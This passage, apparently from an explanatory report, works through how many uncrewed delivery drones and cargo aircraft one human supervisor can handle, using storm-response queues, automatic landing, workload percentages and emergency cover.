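|---|---|---|
| No change, five operators | 30 | 6 minutes |
| Ten operators | 30 | 3 minutes |
| Launches stop five minutes before the storm | 15 | 3 minutes |
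| Automatic landing works for 80% of the drones | 6 | 2 minutes |
| Launch stop and automatic landing together | 3 | 1 minute |

Stopping launches five minutes early shortens the queue as much as doubling the staff and delays only about 50 deliveries, so the company could tolerate many false alarms. But stopping early requires a forecast, and a storm that appears without warning would leave all 100 drones in the air.

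Automatic landing helps even without a forecast, especially when nobody has to approve it. UPS plans safety zones along its routes, and if a serious computer failure cuts a drone's link, the drone flies to the nearest zone and lands. A company would have to check that the zones can take several drones at once. It would also have to test landing in strong wind, because a storm could stop every drone from landing automatically, and the queue would again be 30 drones long.

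Operators can also send the urgent command first and sort out the details later. If telling a drone to turn back takes nine seconds, the five operators can reach all 30 drones in 54 seconds. A single command to every drone in an area would be quicker still, but safety would then depend on each vehicle handling its own surroundings, as with Waymo's blackout setting.

The example depends heavily on operators sharing the drones. If each operator had 20 fixed drones and the storm covered one operator's whole area and half of another's, the first would have 20 requests and the second ten. The last drone would wait until the twentieth minute, while the other three operators had almost nothing to do. Zipline's limit of six drones per dedicated pilot would reduce the longest wait to six minutes, the same as in the shared group with 20 drones per operator.

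### A few large cargo aircraft

The FAA's proposed Part 108 covers flights at or below 400 feet by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, so large cargo aircraft would need approval by another route. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that the proposal also excludes carrying passengers, so Wisk's air taxis would need another route too.

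There appears to be no public approval for one person to supervise several large cargo aircraft, and companies are still at an early stage with them. On August 31, 2026, the manufacturer Elroy Air, the FAA and the state of Louisiana completed what AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) called the first remotely piloted cargo demonstration in a federal programme for new aircraft types. A demonstration flight can show that remote piloting works, but not how many aircraft one person could supervise.

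The ground ratios are even less useful here than for delivery drones. A supervisor who has followed a flight for an hour knows its route, its remaining fuel and the instructions controllers have given, and a colleague from a shared group would have to learn all of that before taking over. A small company also has few people to form such a group.

Setting capacity by workload does carry over to uncrewed aircraft. Suppose each flight needs a supervisor's full attention for 10 minutes at departure and 20 minutes at arrival, and almost none in between. Three aircraft on two-hour flights would keep the supervisor busy 75% of the time, slightly above the 70% limit. On four-hour flights, three aircraft would take up about 38% of the supervisor's time, and even five would take up only about 63%. A cargo company's ratio could therefore depend as much on route length as on its software.

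Those averages assume that no two aircraft arrive together. If two flights land ten minutes apart, the supervisor has to give both full attention for ten minutes. The company could prevent this by spacing departures, as traffic managers do when they limit how many flights enter a sector in 20 minutes. It could also hold a flight on the ground until a landing slot and a supervisor will both be free for its arrival. Winds and delays would still make arrivals overlap sometimes, so a second person would need to be available for them.

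Suppose a storm closes the destination of six aircraft, and two supervisors divide the diversions between them, taking ten minutes per aircraft. They finish the last diversion after 30 minutes, five times as long as for the last drone in the earlier storm. That is acceptable if each aircraft has enough fuel to circle for 45 minutes and controllers have room for the waiting aircraft. Loading a diversion plan before take-off would shorten the work, but six aircraft with the same plan might all head for the same runway.

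An emergency on one aircraft is harder to cover. Suppose two supervisors have three aircraft each, and one has to concentrate on an engine failure. The other takes over the remaining two aircraft and now has five, more than the three that pilots in NASA's simulation found comfortable. A company with ten supervisors could give the two aircraft to different people, who would each have four. A company with only two supervisors would need a third person on duty with no aircraft assigned, which lowers its actual ratio from three aircraft per person to two.
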